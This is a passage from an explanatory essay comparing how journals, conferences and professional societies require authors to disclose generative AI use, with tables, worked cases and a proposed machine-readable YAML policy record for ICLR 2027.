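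Kato objects that legal academics have no practice clear enough to apply. Deciding whether a research assistant deserves co-authorship or only thanks is already hard, and even collecting the relevant literature involves judging what is relevant. The usual advice is to settle the matter with the assistant at the start, which suggests that an outsider cannot easily settle it afterwards. Kato also finds the analogy with human help fragile, and notes the policy's careful wording, which describes the authors' part as an "intellectual contribution" and the AI's as only a "contribution". The editors must therefore weigh two things that their own wording distinguishes.

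It can be hard to judge whether the authors' contribution clearly outweighs the model's when a model has drafted a section, because fields treat research assistants differently. The model has done too much in a field where anyone who drafts a section becomes an author, but the same work is acceptable where assistants draft long memoranda and are credited in a footnote. The test still decides clearer cases. If a model supplied the thesis and most of the argument, the authors' contribution would not clearly outweigh the model's on any view of research assistants.

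Kato worries more broadly that other journals may copy a prominent journal's combination of an unclear threshold, a duty to disclose and severe sanctions. Careful authors could then avoid uses that the editors would have accepted. Opinion on the policy is divided. Niccolò Ridi, in *Can We See Generative AI in International Law Blogging?* (2026), calls it "carefully worded and wisely narrow", while d'Aspremont (2026), in *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, urges academics to stop what the subtitle calls a witch-hunt. According to EJIL:Talk!, EJIL's editors began their own editorial by saying they had used a grammar checker, which many journals would not ask them to report.

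IA over AI (2026), a joint statement by 35 International Relations journals and one book series, pledges to value "human intellectual labour over artificial intelligence". A general commitment like this does not answer any of the five questions. The statement leaves the rules to each journal, so two signatories could treat the same rewritten paragraph differently.

### A journal that allows drafting

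*Integrative and Comparative Biology* (ICB) takes nearly the opposite position from BJPS on drafting. The policy on ICB's site, a draft awaiting final approval, allows AI to be used for "drafting text", reviewing literature and editing for clarity. Authors must produce the insights, interpret the data and draw the conclusions themselves. The drafted results section is therefore acceptable if the researcher decided what the results meant.

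ICB allows generative AI without much enthusiasm. The same page opens with survey quotations, including one that calls generative AI a "mediocrity generator", and the editors add that readers want to hear authors in their own voice. ICB also requires disclosure in two places, may ask for prompts and outputs, and may reject or retract a paper for failure to disclose. A journal can thus be relaxed about use but strict about disclosure, as AAS also is, so describing it only as "permissive" would leave out the disclosure requirements.

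The table below compares policies that answer most of the questions. "None stated" means that the policy does not mention such an exemption or instruction, not that it expressly rules one out.

| Policy and date | May a model draft text? | Trigger | Exempt | Statement contains | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, June 2026 | Apparently, with a genuine contribution from the author | Use in preparing the manuscript | Basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks; specialist accessibility tools | Tool, purpose, oversight | Separate section of the manuscript |
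| ICMJE, January 2026 | Not addressed | Use at any stage | None stated | Tool, purpose | None stated in the AI section |
| AAS, 9 September 2026 | Yes, supervised | Any use in preparing the manuscript | None stated | Tool, purpose | End of article, in the examples |
| BJPS, 7 October 2026 | Strongly discouraged | Any use in conception, research or writing | None stated | Tool and date; exact prompts for complex uses | Directly after the abstract |
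| ICB, draft | Yes | Use of generative AI | None stated | Tool and how the authors used it, by task | End of manuscript and cover letter |

The placement of a disclosure affects who learns about the AI use, and when. Referees at BJPS see the statement before they read the argument, so it must not reveal who the authors are. If the AI use was more complex than translation, the statement can be brief and refer to a full account in an appendix or online supplement. A disclosure in a cover letter normally reaches only the editor. The Open Library of Humanities' *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) does not require its journals to publish a declaration with every article, so readers may never learn about AI use that was disclosed to the editor.

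Policies also differ on whether authors with nothing to report must say so. AAS requires authors to state whether they used AI. The American Association for Thoracic Surgery (AATS), in *Use of artificial intelligence in manuscript preparation*, tells authors they need no statement if they have nothing to disclose. A missing statement therefore makes a submission incomplete under the AAS policy but implies no reportable AI use under the AATS policy.

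### Where copy editing becomes rewriting

Authors most need to know whether they must disclose a paragraph that AI has rewritten, and each policy settles this in a few words. AATS exempts basic tools for grammar, spelling or references "such as Grammarly". That example was probably helpful when Grammarly mainly corrected mistakes. Grammarly can now rewrite whole passages, so an author could claim the exemption for a completely reworded paragraph because the policy names the software. Another author who got the same paragraph from ChatGPT would have to disclose it.

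At John Benjamins, whether authors must disclose their use of generative AI depends on the task. They may use it without disclosure to improve clarity "through spelling or grammar correction", and to format references. The word "through" limits the clarity exemption to those corrections, so it doesn't cover merging and reordering sentences to make a paragraph clearer. Authors still need to check references formatted by a model, because it may introduce errors.

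The Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* separates AI that creates content "from scratch using only a prompt" from more limited tools that act on existing content, including translation tools. This is close to the distinction between AI-generated text and AI-assisted editing. Under this wording, the rewritten paragraph seems to count as work on existing text, however few of the original words survive. Where a policy draws the line matters a lot for translation, which Elsevier and AAS both require authors to disclose.

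Some journals use the boundary to decide which uses of AI are allowed. The Goettingen Journal of International Law's *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) permits AI for "non-substantive tasks" such as language editing and outlining, but not for drafting substantive content. An author who misjudges this boundary has submitted a paper that the journal does not accept, whereas misjudging Elsevier's boundary means leaving out a statement that an editor can ask for later.

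Elsevier's "substantive changes" test is arguably the best of these because it concerns the text itself, but it still requires judgment. Suppose a model merges "We excluded six patients. They had missed the second visit." into "We excluded six patients who had missed the second visit." Elsevier does not specify whether such changes to sentence structure, made throughout a section, are substantive. A strict reader would call for disclosure, while a lenient one would count a change as substantive only if it affects the meaning.

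A workable habit is to ask whether the model rebuilt or reordered sentences across a passage, and whether it altered any claim. If it did either, an author at an Elsevier journal should disclose the edit. An altered claim also needs correcting, whatever the journal requires. Counting changed words would be more exact, but it wouldn't show whether the meaning changed. Merging the sentences about the patients and removing "may" from the claim about pain relief each change only a word or two, but only removing "may" changes the finding.

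The same paragraph can therefore fall under different rules at different journals. Suppose a model rewrote it for readability and the authors disclosed this to an Elsevier journal, which rejected the paper. They could drop the statement at a journal with an exemption like the one thesify described for Springer Nature in June. If they then submitted to BJPS, they would have to include the statement again, directly after the abstract, and the rewriting itself would count against them. Keeping a record of what the model did is easier than reconstructing it for each submission.

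### Do the policies misunderstand the technology?

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that publishers base the wording of their AI rules on folk theories, informal accounts that treat one true feature of a model as the whole explanation. Lin examined clauses from the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association as they stood on 1 April 2026.

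The main complaint is that the clauses confuse a trained model with the product people use. Training fixes a model's internal parameters, but a product built around the model may also search the web, read uploaded files and store conversations, so policies are wrong to attribute every weakness to training. Lin also objects to warnings that the provider can access anything typed into any AI tool, because storage and reuse vary between products. A third complaint is that the SAGE and APS manuscript policies include a sweeping claim about minds, that models cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking".

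SAGE warns that some models "might only have been trained on data up to a specific year", which could leave their knowledge wrong or incomplete. Suppose an author asks for a summary of recent clinical trials. A model without search will miss any trial published after its training ended. A product that searches the web may find the trial but still misreport its result. An author who knows that the product searches the web might think the warning does not apply and skip a necessary check.

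Lin cites a finding that GPT-4, an older model, was 32.6 to 49.0% more accurate on FreshQA, a test of factual accuracy, with retrieved material than without it. Lin proposes that editors ask whether a tool relied only on its training or also retrieved current sources and, in either case, how the author verified the key claims. Asking this would reveal both the missing trial and the misreported one, so it improves on SAGE's wording.

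Lin's criticism of this clause is a little harsh. SAGE's statement is true and qualified with "some" and "might", but Lin attributes to it the stronger idea that incompleteness simply follows from the training date. The clause also explains a risk rather than defining when disclosure is required, so correcting it would not change what authors must report or their duty to check the text.

A mistaken assumption about how AI tools work causes more trouble when it is part of a definition or the condition that triggers disclosure. The Programming Journal's phrase "from scratch using only a prompt" fits a chatbot that answers a typed request. An AI agent might instead draft a discussion section from the authors' data files and notes, plus 20 papers it found by searching. One reader could say that the agent did not work from scratch because it had this material. Another could reply that it did,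 because no draft existed beforehand and the material reaches the model as input, just as a typed prompt does. The journal's distinction would work better if it depended on who wrote the first version of the text, which the authors can answer without knowing how the agent works.

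## Reading a conference's rule: from any use to lists of tasks

The same five questions work for conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their research, but the answers come in a different form because conferences run differently. A journal editor deals with one manuscript at a time and can write to the authors about a missing statement, while a large conference receives thousands of papers within days. The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), counted 19,525 valid submissions that year and desk-rejected 779, meaning they refused them without full review. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that ICML's 2026 conference involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. AI adds to the load, because people can now produce something that looks like a paper without being able to check its claims. ICLR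 gives this as one reason for limiting each author to 20 submissions for 2027.

Organisers can hardly correspond with thousands of authors about borderline cases, so they put their rules into things every author has to use, such as the paper template and the submission form, and publish grounds for desk rejection. The timetable makes mistakes harder to fix. ICLR set the deadline for its 2027 conference at 16 September 2026 and allowed no edits, "no matter how small", until it released the reviews on 29 October. An author who remembered an undisclosed use the day after the deadline had to wait six weeks to correct the paper. At the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS (2026), authors may not revise their papers while they respond to reviews, so the correction would have to wait until after acceptance.

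### Rules that change from year to year

Organisers can change a conference's rules each year, and sometimes they reverse them. In 2026 the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) prohibited authors from generating text with a language model, but allowed help with grammar and fluency if they disclosed it. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may use AI to create content if they disclose substantive uses, such as generating ideas. A paper with a properly disclosed AI-drafted section therefore broke the 2026 rule but is acceptable for 2027.

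According to *About LLMs* (Kellenberger, 2024), the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) let authors use any tools they found productive, as long as they took responsibility for the result. For 2027, CVPR requires a statement about AI in every paper.

Small changes in wording can matter too. In 2025, NeurIPS exempted spell checkers, grammar suggestions and "programming aid for editing purposes", which might mean help editing code or help editing prose. The 2026 text lists "aid for editing purposes" and "basic code assistance" separately and exempts both.

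Someone preparing a paper for ICML in December 2026 should therefore read the 2027 call for papers, since the 2026 rule is at best an indication of the 2027 one. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announces the call with a deadline of 22 January.

### Declaring any use

ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and in the submission form. The organisers' examples included improving grammar, drafting whole sections, suggesting research ideas and analysing results. The organisers also allowed for a model producing an entire piece of research, as long as a human author was accountable for it.

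The organisers based this rule on the conference's Code of Ethics, which requires authors to acknowledge all contributions to the research. That is a good reason to disclose an idea or an experiment that came from a model, but a weaker reason to disclose a corrected comma, since authors don't normally credit a spell checker as a contributor.

In practice, the organisers focused on serious cases. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, first had to find concrete evidence, such as invented references. An author who failed to mention a grammar correction had broken the rule but was unlikely to have the paper rejected for it.

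CVPR's 2027 rule also covers any use of generative AI in the research or the writing, but the penalty works differently. The organisers desk-reject any paper that lacks a short "LLM Usage Statement", which is required even if the authors used no generative AI. The statement does not count towards the eight-page limit.

Every paper must include the statement, so software can check for it without knowing how the authors worked. A paper is rejected if its author used no AI but forgot to say so. The software cannot tell whether the statement is true, so an author who used AI heavily and wrote "none" passes this check.

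### Disclosing only what is unusual

In 2026, NeurIPS required authors to describe agents or language models used "in implementing the method" if they were an "important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". This description had to go with the experimental setup. Authors did not have to document spell checkers, grammar suggestions, editing help or basic help with code.

How this applies to the results section drafted from notes is unclear. Drafting is more than editing, so the exemption does not clearly cover it, but drafting is not part of implementing the method either. The organisers also welcome any tool for preparing and writing a paper, provided authors make sure the content is correct and original. The natural reading is that authors did not have to disclose the drafting. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that ICLR 2026 required authors to declare routine language editing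 and NeurIPS did not. If NeurIPS did not require them to disclose drafting either, the two conferences' rules differed by more than the treatment of routine editing.

Code raises a similar problem, because the rule exempts basic code assistance and authors have to decide where basic help ends. The organisers' example is a paper about using a language model as a search heuristic, where the model is part of the method. More extensive help with code, such as an agent writing the training code, presumably also counts when it is important enough, since otherwise there would be no need for the exemption.

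### Conferences that limit the text itself

Some conferences restrict what a model may write, even if authors disclose its use. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence prohibited model-generated text at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, unless the text was part of a paper's experimental analysis, but it let authors use a model to edit or polish their own writing. This summary comes from AI Usage Cards' *AI Conference Deadlines and Disclosure Planning*, a guide published with a tool for recording AI use. The exception for experimental analysis is needed because a paper on how chatbots answer medical questions, for example, has to print some of the answers.

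ICML had much the same ban in 2023, but for 2026 it allowed authors to use generative AI in writing and research, as AI Usage Cards also notes. A researcher could therefore have submitted the AI-drafted results section to ICML, after checking the call for papers for any duty to disclose the drafting. The researcher could not have submitted it to AAAI-26, even with a full account of how it was drafted.

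Rules can differ as much between tracks at one conference as between conferences. NeurIPS applied its main rule to the 2026 track for evaluations and datasets. But for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, it required human authors to write substantially the whole text and limited AI to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors could still use AI in the underlying research. At submission, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

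The track's chairs argue that generated text can differ from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to do the checking. A disclosure statement would not reduce that work, which partly explains why the chairs chose a limit. They later desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and for another 123 they asked the authors to show that they had complied. The chairs also used the declarations as evidence. If authors had declared no AI use, or declared nothing, the chairs acted on a lower score from an AI detector, and they rejected 22 papers on that basis.

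When it explained these decisions, NeurIPS (2026) conceded that the terms of the rule were "inherently ambiguous" and grouped common uses by whether they were allowed. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permissible. Heavy line editing, restructuring and translation were borderline. Generating a passage from a one-sentence plan was clearly impermissible, as was making minor edits to an AI-written passage. The rewritten paragraph is thus a borderline case, and the section drafted from notes almost certainly breaks the rule. The chairs published this guidance after the deadline of 6 May, too late for authors to use it.

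### What the societies treat as the trigger

Many conferences rely on the policy of a professional society, and the societies disagree about when AI use must be disclosed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has the widest reach. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found 21 leading conferences that link to, mention or quote its authorship policy.

ACM allows authors to use generative AI to create content, but they must fully disclose this in the paper, for example in the acknowledgements. The drafted results section clearly counts as created content, and a grammar correction apparently doesn't. The rewritten paragraph is a doubtful case, but ACM tells authors who are uncertain to "err on the side of caution" and disclose. This instruction is useful because it lets authors settle the doubtful case without emailing the organisers.

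ACM's sample statement is much less useful. In it, the authors state that they used ChatGPT to generate sections of the work, "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who used a model only to draft a table and copied this sentence unchanged would falsely report generated data and citations.

ACL makes disclosure depend on how novel the model's contribution is, so its 2023 rules treated polishing text, describing well-known concepts and suggesting new ideas differently. A results section that a model drafts from the authors' notes does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because its content is new but came from the authors. A novelty test works better for a literature review or a suggested hypothesis, where it is easier to tell what the model added.

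*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* summarises the policies of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and AAAI as applying to any use of AI, with little guidance on when or where to disclose it. None of the four societies specifies what details a statement must contain. Conferences can fill some of these gaps. CVPR, for example, instructs authors to put a statement in the paper. CVPR papers must also comply with IEEE's policies, because an IEEE society co-sponsors the conference. AAAI-26 allowed authors to have a model polish their text, but under the society's policy they should still have disclosed it.

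### The ICLR 2027 task lists

For 2027, ICLR replaced its any-use rule with something more detailed. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* names 28 common research tasks, and authors must disclose AI use for 12 of them and should preferably disclose it for the other 16. Arranged by stage of research, they are:

| Stage | Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|---|
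| Ideas and literature | Propose or refine hypotheses | Brainstorm; discover topics or gaps; search for information; identify relevant literature; summarise or analyse literature |
| Theory and mathematics | Develop theoretical models or conceptual frameworks; formulate mathematical claims; provide critical ingredients for proofs; help write proofs | None |
| Data collection | Generate synthetic data sets; clean and reformat data | Formulate survey or interview questions; transcribe recordings |
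| Methods and experiments | Design or give feedback on methods or experiments; implement methods | Suggest experimental parameters; create or edit code; create artifacts |
| Analysis | Support qualitative and thematic analysis; interpret results | Create or modify figures or images |
| Writing | Translate | Draft parts of the paper; edit for readability; suggest a structure; propose a title or keywords; format references |

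The tasks that authors must disclose mostly concern the science, while disclosure is only recommended for nearly all of the writing. This includes drafting the results section from notes, unlike at most journals. But if the notes contained only numbers and the model worked out what they meant, it also interpreted the results, and authors must disclose that.

The requirement to disclose translation doesn't fit the rest of the lists. An author who writes a paragraph in Korean and has a model translate it must disclose this, but an author who has a model write the paragraph in English from notes need not. Both a translation and a draft can distort the author's meaning, so that risk doesn't explain the difference. The difference may come from the survey of computer scientists in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, since the lists resemble its ratings.

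The policy also keeps a request from 2026, with no exceptions, that authors state explicitly how they used language models. Read alone, this would make even the recommended disclosures compulsory. The lists are more specific and were presumably meant to narrow it, but an author who discloses every use satisfies both.

ICLR's template includes a model statement, which authors may adapt. In it, they list the required tasks they used AI for, the required tasks they did without AI, and the required tasks that do not apply to the paper. They can then add any recommended tasks, and they end by confirming that they reviewed all the AI-assisted work and take responsibility for it.

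Suppose a paper contains no mathematics, and a model refined its hypothesis, implemented its method and tidied its prose. The statement would list the hypothesis and the implementation as AI-assisted. It would mark the three tasks about mathematical claims and proofs as not applicable, and the remaining required tasks, such as translation, as done without AI or not applicable. The authors could also mention the tidied prose. Readers would learn what the model had not done, which a conventional acknowledgement rarely includes.

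The model statement also prompts authors to describe their checks. ICLR's examples are surveying the literature manually to make sure a model's ideas were not plagiarised, and having two authors test the code it wrote. These descriptions are much more informative than Elsevier's fixed sentence about having reviewed the content. But ICLR's statement refers only to "generative AI tools" and has no place for a product name or version, so it is little help to anyone trying to reproduce the work.

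Authors put the disclosure in a mandatory section of the paper, outside the page limit, and enter some of the same information in the submission form. Papers are anonymous during review, and ICLR desk-rejects any that reveal their authors, so a team could be rejected for naming its company's unreleased model in the disclosure. AI Usage Cards advises authors to use neutral wording that doesn't identify a lab or unpublished system. After the decisions, due on 9 December 2026, ICLR will attach names to every submitted paper, including the rejected ones, so colleagues and employers will be able to read what each team disclosed.

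If a model introduces a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or a misrepresentation into a paper, ICLR holds the authors responsible for violating its Code of Ethics and may desk-reject the paper. Disclosing the model's role does not excuse an invented reference. The policy sets no specific penalty for leaving a required task out of the disclosure section, or for omitting the section entirely. A deliberately false disclosure probably violates the Code of Ethics too, since the 2026 organisers quoted it as forbidding researchers to make deliberately false or misleading claims.

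### What an author can decide without asking

The table below applies five of these rules to the three familiar cases and to an agent that writes the code for a paper's main method.

| Rule | Grammar correction | Rewritten paragraph | Results section drafted from notes | Main method coded by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| CVPR 2027 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
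| ACM | Apparently not needed | Doubtful, so disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Not needed | Not needed, as editing help | Apparently not needed | Depends on its importance |
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended; required if the model interpreted the results | Required |

An any-use rule leaves authors the least to decide. They only need to know whether they used AI, although that is getting harder to answer as ordinary software acquires AI features. Readers, however, have to pick out the statements that matter from thousands about grammar. The rule also doesn't help authors decide what to write.

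A threshold such as "important, original, or non-standard" spares authors and readers trivial disclosures, especially when the organisers list exemptions as NeurIPS does. But authors must judge any use that is neither exempt nor obviously covered, and they have an interest in the answer. Two honest co-authors could easily disagree about whether an agent's code was important. What counts as "non-standard" also changes with common practice. Using an agent to tune a model's training settings might have been unusual in 2024 and routine by 2026, so the duty to describe it could lapse without any change in the rule. Authors would still have to describe tuning that was important to the result, but that again requires them to judge importance.

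With a task list, authors can look up most of the answers. They may still be unsure which entry fits, since ICLR requires disclosure for implementing methods but only recommends it for creating code. The lists also omit some tasks, such as having an agent run experiments overnight, though they cover designing experiments and interpreting the results. Nor do they distinguish how much a model contributed. Suggesting one refinement to a hypothesis and proposing the paper's central idea both come under "propose or refine hypotheses", so readers can tell them apart only if the authors elaborate.

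For a large conference, the task list is probably the best of these designs, because authors can settle more cases themselves and readers get more useful statements. It would work better with ACM's instruction to disclose when in doubt. The team whose agent ran experiments overnight could then disclose the agent's work without waiting for a reply from the organisers.

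## Writing a policy as a machine-readable record

ICLR's 2027 task lists are already close to machine-readable because the organisers replaced one broad question about disclosure with 28 narrow ones. Most venues publish prose, which someone has to break up into a policy record before a program can look anything up in it. It is easy to choose a file format for the record, but harder to decide which questions it should answer and what to enter when the policy has no clear answer.

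### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Most rules in an AI policy are obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Software standards already use this division. One example is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), the standards body World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)'s formal notation for the terms on which people may use films, documents and other content. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) builds every policy from permissions, prohibitions and "duties", its word for obligations.

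One policy usually combines several of these. Elsevier lets authors use a model to reorganise a paragraph but requires them to disclose it, while AAAI-26 prohibited model-drafted sections even if authors disclosed them. A record therefore needs separate fields for permission and disclosure.

Anyone who encodes a policy in ODRL also has to decide whether to attach the duty to disclose to the permission or enter it separately, which most prose policies leave open. If the duty is attached, an author may use a model for drafting only if they disclose it. If it is separate, the drafting is allowed in any case, and an author who doesn't disclose it has broken only the disclosure rule. Authors should disclose either way, but an integrity committee may care whether it is investigating forbidden drafting or a missing statement.

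ICLR recommends that authors disclose AI use for 16 tasks, and an author who ignores the recommendation has apparently broken no rule. W3C's core model has terms for obligations, permissions and prohibitions but not for recommendations, though it lets a community define a "profile" that adds new kinds of rule. Without such a profile, an encoder must record disclosure for the 16 tasks as either compulsory or exempt, and both would be wrong. Exemptions also need care, because removing the duty to disclose a use does not establish that the venue permits it.

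### The fields of a record

About half the fields in the record come from the five questions for reading a policy. The other fields identify who and what the rule covers, and where the encoder found it.

| Field | What it records | Examples of values |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Venue, year, article type or track | ICLR, 2027, all papers |
| Role | Whose conduct the rule covers | Author; reviewer; editor |
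| Task | What the model did | Translate; draft text; create code |
| Status of the use | Whether the venue allows the task | Permitted; permitted on a condition; discouraged; prohibited |
| Trigger | What makes disclosure due | Any use; use above a threshold; a listed task |
| Exemptions | Uses that authors need not report | Spelling checks; reference managers |
| Required content | What the statement must contain | Tool; version; purpose; checks by the authors |
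| Location | Where the statement goes | Methods; separate section; cover letter; submission form |
| Consequence | What the venue may do after a particular breach | Request for correction; desk rejection; retraction |
| Source | The page and sentence behind each value | Page title; quoted wording; saved copy |
| Date | When the rule applies and when the encoder checked it | Submission period; date on page; date retrieved |

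The record needs a role field because many academics are both authors and reviewers at the same conference, and the rules for each role differ. At ICLR 2027, anyone with three or more submissions must also review at least six papers. An author who has a model edit a paper for readability should preferably disclose this, but a reviewer who has a model edit a review in the same way must do so, under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*. The reviewer must also paste the original, self-written assessment and any exchanges with the model into a box on the reviewing form. If a model introduces falsehoods into the review, the organisers may desk-reject every paper the reviewer has submitted. Because the trigger, content, location and consequence all differ, a program that used the reviewers' record by mistake would give an author wrong answers in almost every field.

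The status field needs more values than "permitted" and "prohibited". BJPS strongly discourages some uses without prohibiting them, and ICB permits drafting only if the authors interpret the data themselves. Recording these rules as "prohibited" and "permitted" would make the BJPS entry too strict and the ICB entry too lenient.

Someone encoding a policy can describe its required content using categories from research on the disclosure statements that authors write. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* sorts the details in these statements under headings that include tasks done with AI, tasks done without it, human oversight, responsibility for the outcome and the purpose of the disclosure. With fixed values like these, a program can compare venues directly. Elsevier's required content would be recorded as tool, purpose and oversight. ICLR's sample statement, which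 names no tool, would be recorded as tasks done with AI, tasks done without it, oversight and responsibility.

A record needs to link each consequence to the breach that triggers it. CVPR desk-rejects papers for a missing statement, whereas under ICLR's policy only a model's errors can lead to desk rejection. Recording both as "consequence: desk rejection" would make the two rules look the same.

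Any field may also have no answer, and a blank entry would hide the reason. A field is "not stated" if the encoder read the whole policy and found nothing on the point. Software can then look at the publisher's or society's policy one level up. A field is "unclear" if the policy's wording supports two answers, in which case the software should ask a person. If nobody has read the page yet, the field is "not checked", and a fail-closed tool should stop until a person has read it. A field is "not applicable" if the question does not arise, as with the location of a statement that no one has to write.

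### ICLR 2027 as a record

The following record covers the whole ICLR 2027 policy for authors. It uses YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. The task names shorten ICLR's wording, and anything after a # is a comment.

```yaml
scope: {venue: ICLR, year: 2027, papers: all}
role: author
status: permitted            # implied; no listed task is forbidden
trigger: listed_task
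disclosure_required: [refine_hypotheses, develop_theory,
  formulate_maths_claims, supply_proof_ingredients,
  help_write_proofs, generate_synthetic_data, clean_data,
  design_or_critique_methods, implement_methods,
  analyse_qualitative_data, interpret_results, translate]
disclosure_recommended: [brainstorm, find_topics_or_gaps,
  search_for_information, identify_literature,
  summarise_literature, write_survey_questions,
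  transcribe_recordings, suggest_parameters,
  create_or_edit_code, create_artifacts,
  create_or_edit_figures, draft_text, edit_for_readability,
  suggest_structure, propose_title_or_keywords,
  format_references]
unlisted_tasks: unclear      # general request may cover them
exemptions: not_stated
content:
  format: template_that_authors_may_adapt
  items: [required_tasks_with_ai, required_tasks_without_ai,
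    required_tasks_not_applicable, recommended_tasks_with_ai,
    review_of_ai_work, responsibility]
  tool_name: not_stated
  tool_version: not_stated
location: [section_outside_page_limit, submission_form]
consequence:
  model_falsehood_or_plagiarism: possible_desk_rejection
  missing_disclosure: not_stated
later_revisions: not_stated
source: [author_policy_page, author_guidelines_page]
date: {on_page: none, deadline: 2026-09-16, retrieved: 2026-12-01}
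```

Suppose a team reports using a model to refine its hypothesis, transcribe its interviews and format its references. A program would find the first task listed as required and the other two as recommended, so the team must disclose the first and may disclose the others. The location field specifies that the team needs both a section in the paper and an entry in the form. The content field requires more information from the team, because ICLR's template accounts for every required task. The program has to ask about the other eleven before it can fill in the template.

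The encoder had to make some decisions even with this fairly clear policy. ICLR does not state that authors may use AI for the 28 tasks, so the encoder inferred the value "permitted" from the request to disclose them. The record marks tasks that appear on neither list as unclear, because the policy's general request for disclosure might cover them. ICLR also lets authors revise their papers during the public discussion, which in 2026 ran from 29 October to 11 November, but the policy does not mention AI first used in a revision. A team that used a model to write a new proof in November would be wise to update its statement, although the record contains no requirement to do so.

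The 2026 record would be much shorter. That year ICLR required authors to disclose "any use of an LLM", so one trigger value would replace both lists. A program that applied the 2027 record to a 2026 paper would wrongly exempt a grammar correction from disclosure, so the record's scope should include the year.

### Five tests of machine readability

Underscores can make a file look more machine-readable than it is. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) offers tests for whether a file is machine-readable. Thom Vaughan works at the Common Crawl Foundation, which collects web pages in bulk. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards. It has no official standing and expires in January 2027. It is mainly about whether crawlers may use web content, but its definitions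 apply to any policy.

In the first version of the draft, from early July 2026, Vaughan ranked five properties of a policy from least to most demanding: discoverable, parseable, interpretable, actionable and verifiable. The version of 24 July drops the ranking and treats parseability and interpretability as the core of machine readability, with the other three independent of them and of each other. The change makes sense because a policy can easily have a "higher" property without a "lower" one. For example, a publisher could cryptographically sign a page of prose, making it verifiable but still useless to a program.

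The ICLR record does well on some of these tests and badly on others.

- **Parseable** means that every program recovers the same structure from the file. The record passes. If someone had pasted ICLR's whole page into a single field, a program would recover only one long string of prose.
- **Interpretable** means that each term points to a shared, published definition. Vaughan contrasts a field called "may_train", whose meaning the reader has to guess, with a term that a specification defines. The record fails here, since "implement_methods" is only a label for a phrase that ICLR never defined.
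- **Actionable** means that the record settles the particular action someone is about to take. It settles a translation from Korean. It does not settle a script that an agent wrote for the experiments.
- **Discoverable** means that a program can find the record by a general method, starting from the thing it covers. A file in one researcher's folder is not discoverable, while a file at a fixed address on every conference's website would be.
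- **Verifiable** means that a user can confirm that someone with authority issued the record and that nobody has altered it. An outsider's record of ICLR's policy fails, however accurate it is, because only the organisers can speak for ICLR.

Vaughan sets no passing score, and users need different things. Someone comparing hundreds of journals mainly needs terms that mean the same in every record. An author with a day left before the deadline needs an answer, but should still check it against the venue's own page, because a venue such as ICLR is not bound by a third party's file.

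For decisions about web content, Vaughan rules out replacing the record with a language model that reads the policy whenever a question comes up. A model may answer the same question differently at different times, and to check its answer, a person has to do the reading that the model was supposed to replace. The text could also contain wording designed to mislead the model. These objections are strongest for crawlers, which visit billions of pages. An author has one manuscript and can check a model's answer against a page of policy in ten minutes. But two co-authors who each ask a model whether to disclose the agent's code may still get different answers, whereas a record that someone has checked gives them both the same answer.

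### Two entries that overlap

The ICLR record doesn't determine whether the agent's script must be disclosed, because code fits two of its tasks. ICLR requires disclosure when AI helps "implement methods" and recommends it when AI helps "create or edit software code". An agent that writes the training code for a paper's new algorithm has done both. There are several ways to resolve this, and each has a drawback.

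If the encoder marked all AI-assisted code as requiring disclosure, software could apply the rule without further input, but the record would be stricter than ICLR's policy. Authors would have to report using a model to tidy a plotting script, and anyone who used the record to study conference rules would misunderstand ICLR's.

Another option is to treat implementing a method as a special case of creating code. The required entry then applies to code that carries out the method, and the recommended entry applies to the rest. This is the most natural reading, because it makes neither entry redundant. Someone still has to decide which scripts are part of the method. The training loop clearly is and the plotting script is not, but the authors may disagree about the code that loads the data or computes the scores.

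The encoder could also split the entry into finer tasks, such as code for the method, for evaluation and for figures, and assign a value to each. This is easy to read and use, but the categories are then the encoder's own, and a user could mistake them for ICLR's. Or the record could return "unclear" and refer authors to the organisers. This is the most faithful option, but it helps authors least on the day of the deadline. It is worth asking the organisers early, because one published answer would settle the matter for every later paper.

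It is probably best to keep ICLR's two entries and have the software show authors the question, "Did a model write code that carries out the method your paper proposes or tests?" If they are unsure, the software should default to disclosure. At ICLR, they would then add a sentence, which doesn't count toward the page limit.

Translation causes a similar problem. ICLR requires authors to disclose translation but only recommends that they disclose edits for readability. If an author writes a paragraph in rough English with three phrases left in Korean, and a model turns it into fluent English, the model has translated the phrases and edited the rest, so both rules apply to the same paragraph.

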